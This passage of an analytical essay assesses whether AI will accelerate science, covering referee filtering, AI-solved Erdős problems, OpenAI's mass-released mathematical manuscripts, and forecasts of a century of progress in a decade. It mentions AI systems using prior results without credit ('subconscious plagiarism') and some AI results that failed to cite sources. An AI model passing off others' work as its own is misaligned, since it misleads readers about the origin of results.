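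The evidence that progress has slowed is less convincing than these mechanisms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the writer Matt Clancy, who found that the share of Nobel-winning work published in the 20 years before the prize fell from 90 per cent in 1970 to 50 per cent in 2015. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, but it could also mean that they have become more common, because the number of prizes is limited and a backlog of discoveries would make winners wait longer. In the comments at AI as Normal Technology, where the essay first appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the decline in disruptive papers is a preliminary finding and say this is why they rely on several kinds of evidence.

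A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the leaders it criticises were predicting very different systems. This seems to be the best reply, because the limit is human attention, and systems that could read every paper, recognise the important ones and build on them would not face the same limit. The changes in citation that Kusumegi and colleagues found are a small sign that even early language models can help scientists find neglected work. But the objection depends on what future systems can do, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at telling a promising approach from a weak one.

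In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares the present forecasts to the productivity paradox, the long wait before the effect of computers showed up in productivity figures. The comparison is a better reason to expect a delay than a permanent failure, since American productivity grew faster from the mid-1990s.

### What referees can filter out

Until machines can do the judging, people have to find the first-rate papers among the rest, and this gets harder as ordinary papers multiply. Suppose a referee passes 90 per cent of first-rate papers and 10 per cent of the others. That is generous, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed. Now suppose AI raises submissions tenfold without adding any first-rate ones:

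| Submissions | First-rate | First-rate papers passed | Other papers passed | First-rate share of papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The referee is as good as before and still passes 90 first-rate papers, but a reader now has to go through 112 published papers to find one of them, up from about 12. If the journal has room for only 1,080 papers and picks them at random from those that pass, it will publish about ten first-rate papers instead of 90.

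If a referee is nine times as likely to pass a first-rate paper as an ordinary one, a paper that passes has nine times the odds of being first-rate that it had before review. Odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, and odds of 1 to 999 become 1 to 111. Polished prose can make ordinary papers harder to screen out. With starting odds of 1 to 999, if the referee passed 20 per cent of ordinary papers instead of 10, the first-rate share of passed papers would fall to less than half of one per cent.

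None of this happens if the extra papers have the same mix of quality as the old ones. The share of passed papers that are first-rate then stays at 8.3 per cent, even though referees have ten times as much to read.

The simplest defence is to keep the worst papers away from referees. ArXiv now suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). It also asks for proof of peer review before it accepts review articles in computer science, according to The Decoder, although that leaves the screening to journals and conferences. These rules catch only careless authors. According to a count reported by The Next Web, one paper in 277 had a fabricated reference in early 2026, about ten times the rate in 2023. Removing all those papers would reduce the total by less than half of one per cent.

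A limit on how many papers each author may submit would reduce the number of submissions much further. It would also raise the share of first-rate papers if authors know which of their papers are best. Otherwise, it would remove first-rate and ordinary papers in equal proportion.

A second referee helps more than one might expect. If the 10,080 papers that pass the first referee go to another who makes independent errors at the same rates, 1,080 will pass again, and 81 of them will be first-rate. That is nearly as good as before the flood of papers. But somebody still has to read all 100,000 papers in the first round.

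An AI reviewer could do that first round. If it were as accurate as the referee in the example, human referees would have about as many papers to read as they had at the start. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, describes testing whether language models can pick out the more rigorous papers as a next step. In the tests of AI agents, the agents' own reviewer never accepted their papers, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

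Authors could also use the same automated reviewer before they submit, and keep revising until the paper passes. If each of ten versions of an ordinary paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, 65 per cent of ordinary papers would eventually pass. The reviewer would therefore have to detect faults that rewriting can't remove, which it could do, for example, by running the code or repeating the analysis. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole argument.

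## Mathematics produced by AI systems

Mathematicians can often establish that a result is correct without judging its importance. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, against a few basic axioms. This makes mathematics the clearest case of what happens when AI systems multiply output. Since December 2025, Google DeepMind, the research institute Epoch AI and OpenAI have each tried AI systems on long lists of unsolved problems. For each list, we can at least partly trace how many attempts led to results that experts value.

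The first two lists come from questions posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the 20th century. Some of his questions are famous and others almost forgotten. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public database of more than a thousand of them.

### From 700 problems to five new answers

In December 2025, DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open in Bloom's database. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what became of its answers:

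| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved versions of the problems that Erdős had not intended. Someone had left out a condition when copying the problem, or a technical term had two meanings, and the unintended version was often trivial. In one case the error was in Erdős's own paper.

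Eight of the other 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Of the five new answers, three settled only part of a problem. The experts on the team thought none of the five deserved a research paper of its own, and some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. The best one did lead to a paper, after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it.

Searching the literature took longer than checking the proofs. The team had counted nine answers as new before the search was complete. Five remained afterwards, and the team thinks it quite likely that somebody had found those years ago too, without publishing them. The team may also have missed some good answers, because it didn't have enough experts to grade the 488 that Aletheia's checker rejected.

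### What a proof checker can filter out

If someone had translated all 200 graded answers into Lean, and it had accepted exactly the 63 correct ones, the share of new results would have risen from 2.5 per cent to 8 per cent. The odds would have improved a little more than threefold, compared with ninefold for the imaginary referee who screened papers earlier in this report. The referee made mistakes but was judging quality, whereas a perfect proof checker tests only correctness. It can't detect that Erdős meant a different question, or that a paper from 1981 already contains the answer.

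A Lean proof may also differ from the proof people read. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two proofs don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. If so, the result is right, but nobody has machine-checked the argument in the paper.

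Both difficulties are smaller if experts choose the question and check its Lean statement before an AI system sees it. The proof checker then only has to verify the system's answer to that exact question, and the experts have already judged whether the question is worth answering.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

For Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on open mathematical conjectures. From 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he considered the hardest and most interesting. He included a conjecture only if a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, a much higher standard than any of Aletheia's answers met. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

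A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405.

That third conjecture is number 1 in Bloom's database and dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling each time gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found more compact sets, in which the largest number is about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős believed that this fraction could not fall below some fixed positive limit. Astra showed that it can be made as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

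Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with more money, and raised the total from two solutions to five. The fixed-budget run had cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. So about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. If solutions had grown in proportion to spending, there would have been about 22, and if they had grown with the square root of spending, there would have been six or seven.

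These numbers are too small to identify a curve, and the extra money went on the same 68 conjectures. New problems of the same difficulty might have brought better returns. But the result shows how quickly returns can fall on a fixed list. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures without success.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from OpenAI.

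### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, then OpenAI's most expensive public service.

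If each family represents one solved problem, the model succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. The three hours apply only to the published results. If the failed attempts used as much computing time, each success took about 32 hours, including the failures.

At release, 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later reported that about 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument that two of them depended on, and revised another 14.

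Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and recorded a Lean version of the main result for 19. Some of the largest claims had none:

| Claimed result | What it means | Lean version on 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | A large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | Partly inspected |
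| The Unique Games Conjecture is true | Many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately | Yes |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4 | For very large tables of numbers, multiplication needs far fewer steps than the school method | Yes |
| Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals is undecidable | No program can tell whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
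| Kakeya sets in four dimensions have dimension four | A set containing a line segment in every direction can't be too thin | No |

Xie relied on an AI system to read each family and did not run any of the Lean proofs, so the last column records what OpenAI supplied, not the results of an independent check.

OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists but hasn't published it, so other mathematicians can't yet assess it. If the general Kakeya proof is right, it includes the four-dimensional result of three weeks earlier as a special case.

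### How many of the results are important

No expert seems to have counted the important results in the whole release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites New Scientist, reports that he thought only seven were noteworthy and that only one had a formally verified proof. If the same proportion of all 719 remaining manuscripts were noteworthy, there would be about 170. But number theory may not be typical, and several manuscripts can deal with the same result.

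Bloom's list provides better evidence, because he chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. Twelve more of them were solved between the time he and Adamczewski wrote their paper and 29 October. OpenAI's release accounts for many of the twelve, so by Bloom's standard it contains several important results in Erdős's fields alone. He estimates that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the ones on his list.

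*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) gives a much larger figure, repeating a claim by a source called Proof of Atlas that the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. This figure reflects the prominence of the questions and includes answers nobody has checked. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted spoke of solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the solutions. An open question need not be important, as Aletheia's answers showed.

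Experts have mostly named single results at the highest level. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved the zeta function result would win an "instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematical discovery, reports general agreement that the results range from that level down to claims that are wrong. The number of AI results that qualify could therefore be a handful, dozens or more than a hundred, depending on whether a result must merit a Fields Medal, merit publication in a leading journal or interest a specialist.

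First impressions of AI results have sometimes been too favourable. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science. After studying the proofs for a few days, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. DeepMind's count of new answers had also fallen from nine to five.

Mathematicians could also underrate results they can't follow. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. The colleague couldn't understand the paper and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If the proof is correct, one of the people best placed to recognise an important result missed it because it was badly explained.

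Many of the manuscripts are more than 100 pages long, and working out what they achieve will probably take years. Even after specialists have confirmed a proof, they may not know how useful its methods are until others try them. Xie reports one early attempt, in which a lemma from a manuscript on simple computing circuits was used to prove a theorem about more complex circuits. Xie also points out that a lemma can be sound even if the larger proof fails.

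In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test AI models could close lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. If a problem matters mainly because of the ideas people develop while working on it, a correct but unreadable solution could be worth less than the problem's fame suggests.

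### Old theorems in new places

The AI results draw heavily on earlier work, some of it obscure. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered one of the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved, although the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Several other early AI solutions closely followed arguments by Carl Pomerance.

Xie found the same pattern in the OpenAI manuscripts, several of which apply an established method in a new setting. One manuscript uses a 1983 theorem about maps to address a question in group theory, and another applies a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to number theory. Xie found many apparently new techniques but no new theory on the scale of the last century's great theories.

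This gives some support to the Ortega hypothesis, because the 1981 remark was a minor contribution that turned out to answer someone else's question. But the theorems from 1983 and 2009 may have been first-rate work, in which case they fit the Newton hypothesis just as well. Deciding between the two hypotheses would require grading the sources of the major AI proofs as carefully as the proofs themselves.

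An AI system that has read most of the literature could make ordinary papers more useful by finding results in them that specialists in another field would never see. It could also use those results without giving credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". A proof checker can't detect this.

### Whether easy problems fall first

AI's early results in mathematics seem to fit the model of research in which the easiest problems are solved first. Feng and colleagues concluded that AI had picked "low-hanging fruit" and that the problems it solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They thought the right expert could have solved any of them easily. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) takes the same view of the Erdős problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January. One of those was almost identical to a question from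 a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

Bloom agrees that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until his website revived them, and that the solutions were simple variations on known techniques. But he makes an exception for three famous problems, and calls the solution of such problems a watershed. The best known concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had found better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

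A problem's reputation is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a machine. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that any network with enough links must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and one survey called the problem among the most tantalizing in its field. Astra proved the full conjecture more than sixty years after it was posed by counting the same arrangements in two ways, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as surprisingly short.

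Calling a problem easy because AI solved it is circular. The success rate over repeated attempts is a better measure of difficulty. Astra solved one of Bloom's conjectures in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, and another in all four attempts. It solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts. It also solved the conjecture whose proof Bloom considers the hardest of the five in one of three attempts, at a cost of $617. The conjectures on the list therefore varied widely in difficulty, at least for this model, and the easiest were solved first.

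However, the easy problems have not run out as we would expect with a fixed list and a fixed method. In December, Aletheia produced new answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the problems it tried, and most of those were minor. By the end of October, a quarter of the problems in Bloom's much harder selection had solutions.

### Better models or more attempts

That rise could have come from better models or from more attempts. In the fixed-budget run, every model had the same number of attempts, so the comparison is fair, although a difference of two solutions is small. The repeated attempts make chance a less likely explanation. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at the two conjectures it solved in that run, each time for less than $300. The four other models made eight attempts at the same two conjectures with that budget and failed every time. The newer model therefore had a much higher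 yield per attempt on these problems.

Most of Bloom's conjectures were presumably among the 700 problems that Aletheia tried in December, since they were already open. Aletheia solved none of Bloom's conjectures, and Astra eventually solved five. We don't know how much computing Aletheia used on each problem, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to better models.

More attempts help mainly with problems just within a model's reach. Astra's record on the two hardest conjectures might suggest a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, which would give it a 70 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts. For most conjectures on the list, the chance per attempt was apparently so low that several attempts made no difference.

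Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, also attributes the change to the models. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that he said they had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which would also suggest a high yield if its figures are accurate. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

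OpenAI has also not released data on the problems its model failed to solve. Without that data, nobody can tell whether the model solved 9 per cent of problems at every level of difficulty, or most of the easy ones and few of the hard ones. In the second case, giving the same model another 4,000 problems would produce many more important results only if the new list had as many problems easy enough for it to solve.

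### Which problems get onto the lists

None of the three lists is a random sample of mathematics. DeepMind's list contained problems that had stayed open because they were hard or because nobody had looked at them. Bloom chose his 68 problems partly by taste, and seven of them concern one kind of set that he and Erdős both liked. He also had to leave out questions that are difficult to state in Lean. OpenAI published the results it considered significant, so its model may have solved other problems that are not among the 372 families.

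All three lists also consist of questions that people had already formulated. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own research, formulating the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A system could solve every problem on Bloom's list and still be poor at finding new problems worth solving.

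## What a tenfold increase in output would bring

The AI results in mathematics cover less than a year, which is too short for the proportional, square-root and logarithmic curves to diverge much. Applying all three to a tenfold increase in output shows what each would predict over several decades.

Take the earlier field with a million papers, which grows by 5 per cent a year and would normally publish 50,000 papers in the coming year. AI systems raise this to 500,000 a year, and output stays at that level. For now, assume that the extra papers are as good as the old ones. The stock, in millions of papers, then grows as follows:

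| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 5 per cent | 1 | 1.63 | 2.65 | 4.32 |
| Tenfold jump, then constant output | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |

On the proportional curve, only the number of new papers matters. The field gains 5 million in the first decade instead of 0.63 million, so it makes about eight times as many first-rate findings. On the square-root curve, the gain is the increase in the square root of the stock, which is √6 − √1 = 1.45 with the jump and √1.63 − √1 = 0.28 without it, so the field makes 5.2 times as many. On the logarithmic curve, the gain depends on the ratio of the final stock to the initial stock. The logarithm of 6 is 0.78 and the logarithm of 1.63 is 0.21, so the field makes 3.7 times as many.

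The same steps for later decades give these multiples of the findings under steady growth:

| Decade | Proportional | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Second | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Third | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

In the third decade, the logarithmic field makes fewer first-rate findings than it would have made without AI. Its total is still higher, at 30 in 30 years instead of 16, if each tenfold increase in papers brings 25 such findings. All the multiples fall because the field without AI keeps growing. After about 75 years, the field without AI has as many papers and, on every curve, as many first-rate findings, so the jump in output has only made those findings come earlier.

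A larger jump in output would not prevent the slowdown on the logarithmic curve. The field returns to its old pace of first-rate findings once its stock of papers equals 20 years of output at the new rate, which takes 18 years after a tenfold jump and just under 20 after a thousandfold one.

The outlook is better if output keeps growing by 5 per cent a year from its new level, because the stock then approaches ten times what it would have been. In the long run, the field makes ten times as many first-rate findings a year on the proportional curve and 3.2 times as many on the square-root curve. On the logarithmic curve, it gains a total of 25 extra findings, equal to 47 years of progress at its old pace, and then returns to that pace.

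Cotton-Barratt illustrates the size of such a gain with a medical example. If research spending grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 per cent increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. Under the logarithmic law, a tenfold increase would add just under four years.

These calculations take the logarithm of a field's accumulated output. Chu and Evans's figures for disruptive papers instead fit a logarithm of yearly output. If that pattern held when a field jumped suddenly from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the field would produce 1.7 times as many disruptive papers a year as before, for as long as output stayed at the new level.

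### A century of progress in a decade

Some forecasts for AI go well beyond a tenfold increase in output. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He called this the "compressed 21st century", a phrase quoted in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that technology in general is more likely than not to advance by a century in a decade, unless countries agree to slow AI down. At that speed, the progress made between 1925 and the Moon landing in 1969 would have taken about four years.

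If a century of progress means a hundred times this year's first-rate findings, a field with constant yearly output that wanted to make them in a decade would have to publish 10 times as many papers a year on the proportional curve, 22 times as many on the square-root curve, and 261 times as many on the logarithmic curve. If output on the logarithmic curve then stayed at that level, the second decade would bring only 14 years' worth of progress and the third about eight.

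A century of growth at 5 per cent a year multiplies the stock of papers by 131. Under the logarithmic law, producing that century's first-rate findings in ten years requires the same multiplication, which takes growth of about 63 per cent a year. A field that starts at 50,000 papers a year can't reach that rate at once. If its yearly output rose smoothly, that output would have to slightly more than double every year, reaching nearly 70 million papers in the tenth year. Fitting a second century's findings into the next decade would take the stock from 131 million papers to 17 billion.

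MacAskill and Moorhouse arrive at almost the same growth rate by another route. They define a century of progress by economic productivity, which has grown by about 1.25 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 4 per cent. In their formula,

(growth rate of *A*) = α *S*^λ *A*^(−β),

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is ¾, to allow for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β is 2.4, to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold in a decade, roughly doubling every year.

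The agreement follows from the formula. Rearranging it shows that *A* to the power β grows in line with accumulated research effort, so the logarithm of *A* grows with the logarithm of that effort. If each first-rate finding raises productivity by the same percentage, the number of findings follows Rescher's law. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is therefore consistent with the law, but it requires research effort to grow extremely fast.

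In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favorable formula, in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of current research effort. A tenfold increase in effort would then speed up progress about 2.7 times, and a tenfold speed-up would need about 160,000 times the effort. They expect effort to grow ten-million-fold even in their conservative scenario, which would speed up progress about 13 times. But this formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear" when that difficulty is included.

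### Where the growth could come from

The case for such rapid growth is that companies can add AI researchers much faster than universities can train people. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it first equals human effort. If effort turned into papers at the usual rate, the field in the example would reach 131 million papers in the fifth year.

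*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a weaker version of the argument, that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers could hardly have a negligible effect. That is probably right, but the effect could still be small. The world has about ten million researchers, so a million AI systems that each did one person's work would raise research effort by a tenth. Under the logarithmic law, first-rate findings would at first come about 10 per cent faster. For a large effect, the number of systems would have to keep multiplying, or each would have to do the work of many people.

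Research on AI itself could sustain that growth, because its results let the same computers run more AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when accumulated research doubles. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the accumulated research lets the same computers run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 71 per cent of the time the previous one took. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

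This too is a logarithmic law if we count each doubling of efficiency as one finding. Progress still accelerates because the findings increase the research effort. A theorem about prime numbers or a new drug doesn't do that, so other fields would speed up only by using the resulting AI systems.

The feedback could also fail within AI research. A software-driven explosion is apparently impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two. They put it at only 18 per cent, even assuming that AI systems were better than people at month-long research projects.

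Output in part of mathematics may already be growing this fast. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) tracks a public table of the largest known networks under 126 combinations of two limits, one on the links at each point and one on the steps between any two points. Mathematicians broke records in this table 192 times between January and 7 October 2026, an average of 1.5 per combination. If every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution, the total number of attempts ever made would have to more than quadruple to produce that many new records.

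But better methods could have produced the burst with far fewer attempts. DeBardeleben also warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the burst.

### Weaker papers and better ones

Rescher and his successors worked with papers by people, whose quality they could treat as fairly stable. To see how much this matters, let 450,000 of the field's 500,000 yearly papers come from AI systems, and vary how many ordinary papers each one is worth. These are the findings in the first decade, again as multiples of those under steady growth:

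| Value of an AI paper | Proportional | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an ordinary paper | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One ordinary paper | 8.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Ten ordinary papers | 72 | 21 | 7.9 |

If the AI papers are poor, which curve is right hardly matters. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would belong in the top row at best, while the strongest proofs from OpenAI's model would belong in the bottom row if they hold up. An average would hide this difference, since a few excellent papers among thousands of useless ones are worth more than papers that are all mediocre when the standard is high.

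AI papers may also be too similar to count as separate attempts. DeBardeleben describes a study by Pal and colleagues in which a system built a network of ideas over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding and connecting concepts, but the new ones no longer took it further from its starting point. If such a system wrote ten times as many papers, they would contain far fewer than ten times as many independent ideas.

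### Choosing what to test

AI could also raise the number of first-rate findings without adding any papers, by helping scientists choose better experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a search for something like a drug among a vast number of possible molecules. A predictive model gives each molecule a probability of success. Scientists then test the molecules in order, starting with the most promising, until one succeeds or the next one's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of a test.

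For example, suppose theory and intuition identify 50 molecules worth testing, each with a 1 per cent chance of working as a drug. Scientists who test them one at a time until one works have about a 40 per cent chance of finding a drug and run 40 tests on average. Now suppose an AI system picks 20 molecules with a 4 per cent chance each and shows that the rest aren't worth testing. The chance of finding a drug rises to 56 per cent, and the average number of tests falls to 14. If each test led to one paper, output would fall while discoveries rose, which none of the three curves allows.

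Better choices can't fully prevent falling returns, because the molecules further down the list are less promising. The gain lasts only if predictions keep improving or scientists find new lists to search.

The model also shows why faster thinking may achieve little by itself. Scientists who test one molecule at a time can stop at the first success and use each result to improve the next prediction. In the example, this takes an average of 14 tests, or two weeks if each test takes a day and 14 years if each takes a year. With slow tests, it is better to run all 20 at once, even though some will be unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that investment in faster testing may be necessary before better predictions bring much benefit, and that science could get stuck running slow tests in parallel.

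### Experiments that take time

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) estimates the effect of such delays with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If routine work takes up 90 per cent of research time and the other 10 per cent goes to insights that must come one after another, research can go at most ten times as fast. The article treats this as support for Amodei's forecast, but research would reach that limit only if routine work took no time. With the tenfold speed-up in routine work that the article considers plausible, a century of research would take 19 years, ten for the insights and nine for the rest.

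Robots can reduce some of the delay. According to *Infrastructure First* (2026), a robot scientist called Adam can start up to 1,000 biological experiments a day, and another automated system can make 6,048 thin films. A person typically manages a few experiments a day. But these machines don't make cells grow faster or shorten a five-year drug trial. DeBardeleben adds that they work best where scientists can standardise samples and procedures, and help much less with telescopes, field expeditions or particle accelerators.

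MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow progress, and allow for this by raising the research effort required from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their best reply is that scientists with almost unlimited reasoning could plan each experiment far more carefully, analyse the data in much more detail and replace some experiments with simulations, which could make a laboratory much more productive. The tenfold allowance is still a guess, and more reasoning cannot make up for the delay when progress depends on waiting for a result.

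They also argue that the slowest fields don't determine the overall pace, because mathematics, computer science and other theoretical subjects could make a century's worth of progress on their own. This works only if those subjects make up a large share of science. If they supplied half of all first-rate findings and other fields kept their current pace, they would have to produce such findings 19 times as fast to speed up the total tenfold. Under the logarithmic law, their literature would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year. If they supplied 5 per cent, they would have to go 181 times as fast, and their literature would have to grow nearly 7,000-fold every year.

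*AI in Science* gives a more optimistic formula, in which scientific productivity is the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, ideas and designs, and one for testing them. Making one term ten times as large makes science ten times as productive, however slow the others are. If the four stages instead happened one after another and took equal time, making one ten times as fast would make research only 1.3 times as fast. Agrawal and colleagues write that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back science, which fits the second calculation better than their own formula.

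### Whether extra ordinary papers would help

If the extra 450,000 papers a year are competent but ordinary, their value depends on whether the dependence claim is true. If the Newton hypothesis is right instead, they would be worth very little and could do harm by taking up readers' time. To add much value, AI would then have to produce first-rate work itself or help the best scientists directly. The best evidence for the Newton hypothesis is that top papers tend to cite other top papers.

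AlphaFold is the best example of routine research contributing to a first-rate result. Google DeepMind built this AI system to predict the shapes of proteins, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over several decades, many of them through routine work that few people would call first-rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one, although its predictions don't show everything an experiment can.

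However, AlphaFold depended on measurements, and a language model can write a paper without making any. DeBardeleben points out that a model can't use a measurement nobody has made. He argues that failed experiments would also be worth publishing if the authors recorded the conditions, because later AI systems could then avoid repeating them. The Ortega hypothesis therefore gives a much better reason to multiply experiments than to multiply papers that reinterpret existing data.

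Even if first-rate findings need ordinary work, adding more of it can soon stop helping. For example, if each finding takes one year of a gifted scientist's time and ten years of ordinary work, a field with 100 gifted scientists and 500 ordinary ones can make 50 first-rate findings a year, because it runs out of ordinary work first. If AI multiplied the ordinary work by ten, the number would rise only to 100, because all the gifted scientists would then be busy. Another tenfold increase in ordinary work would add nothing unless AI could also do the gifted scientists' part.
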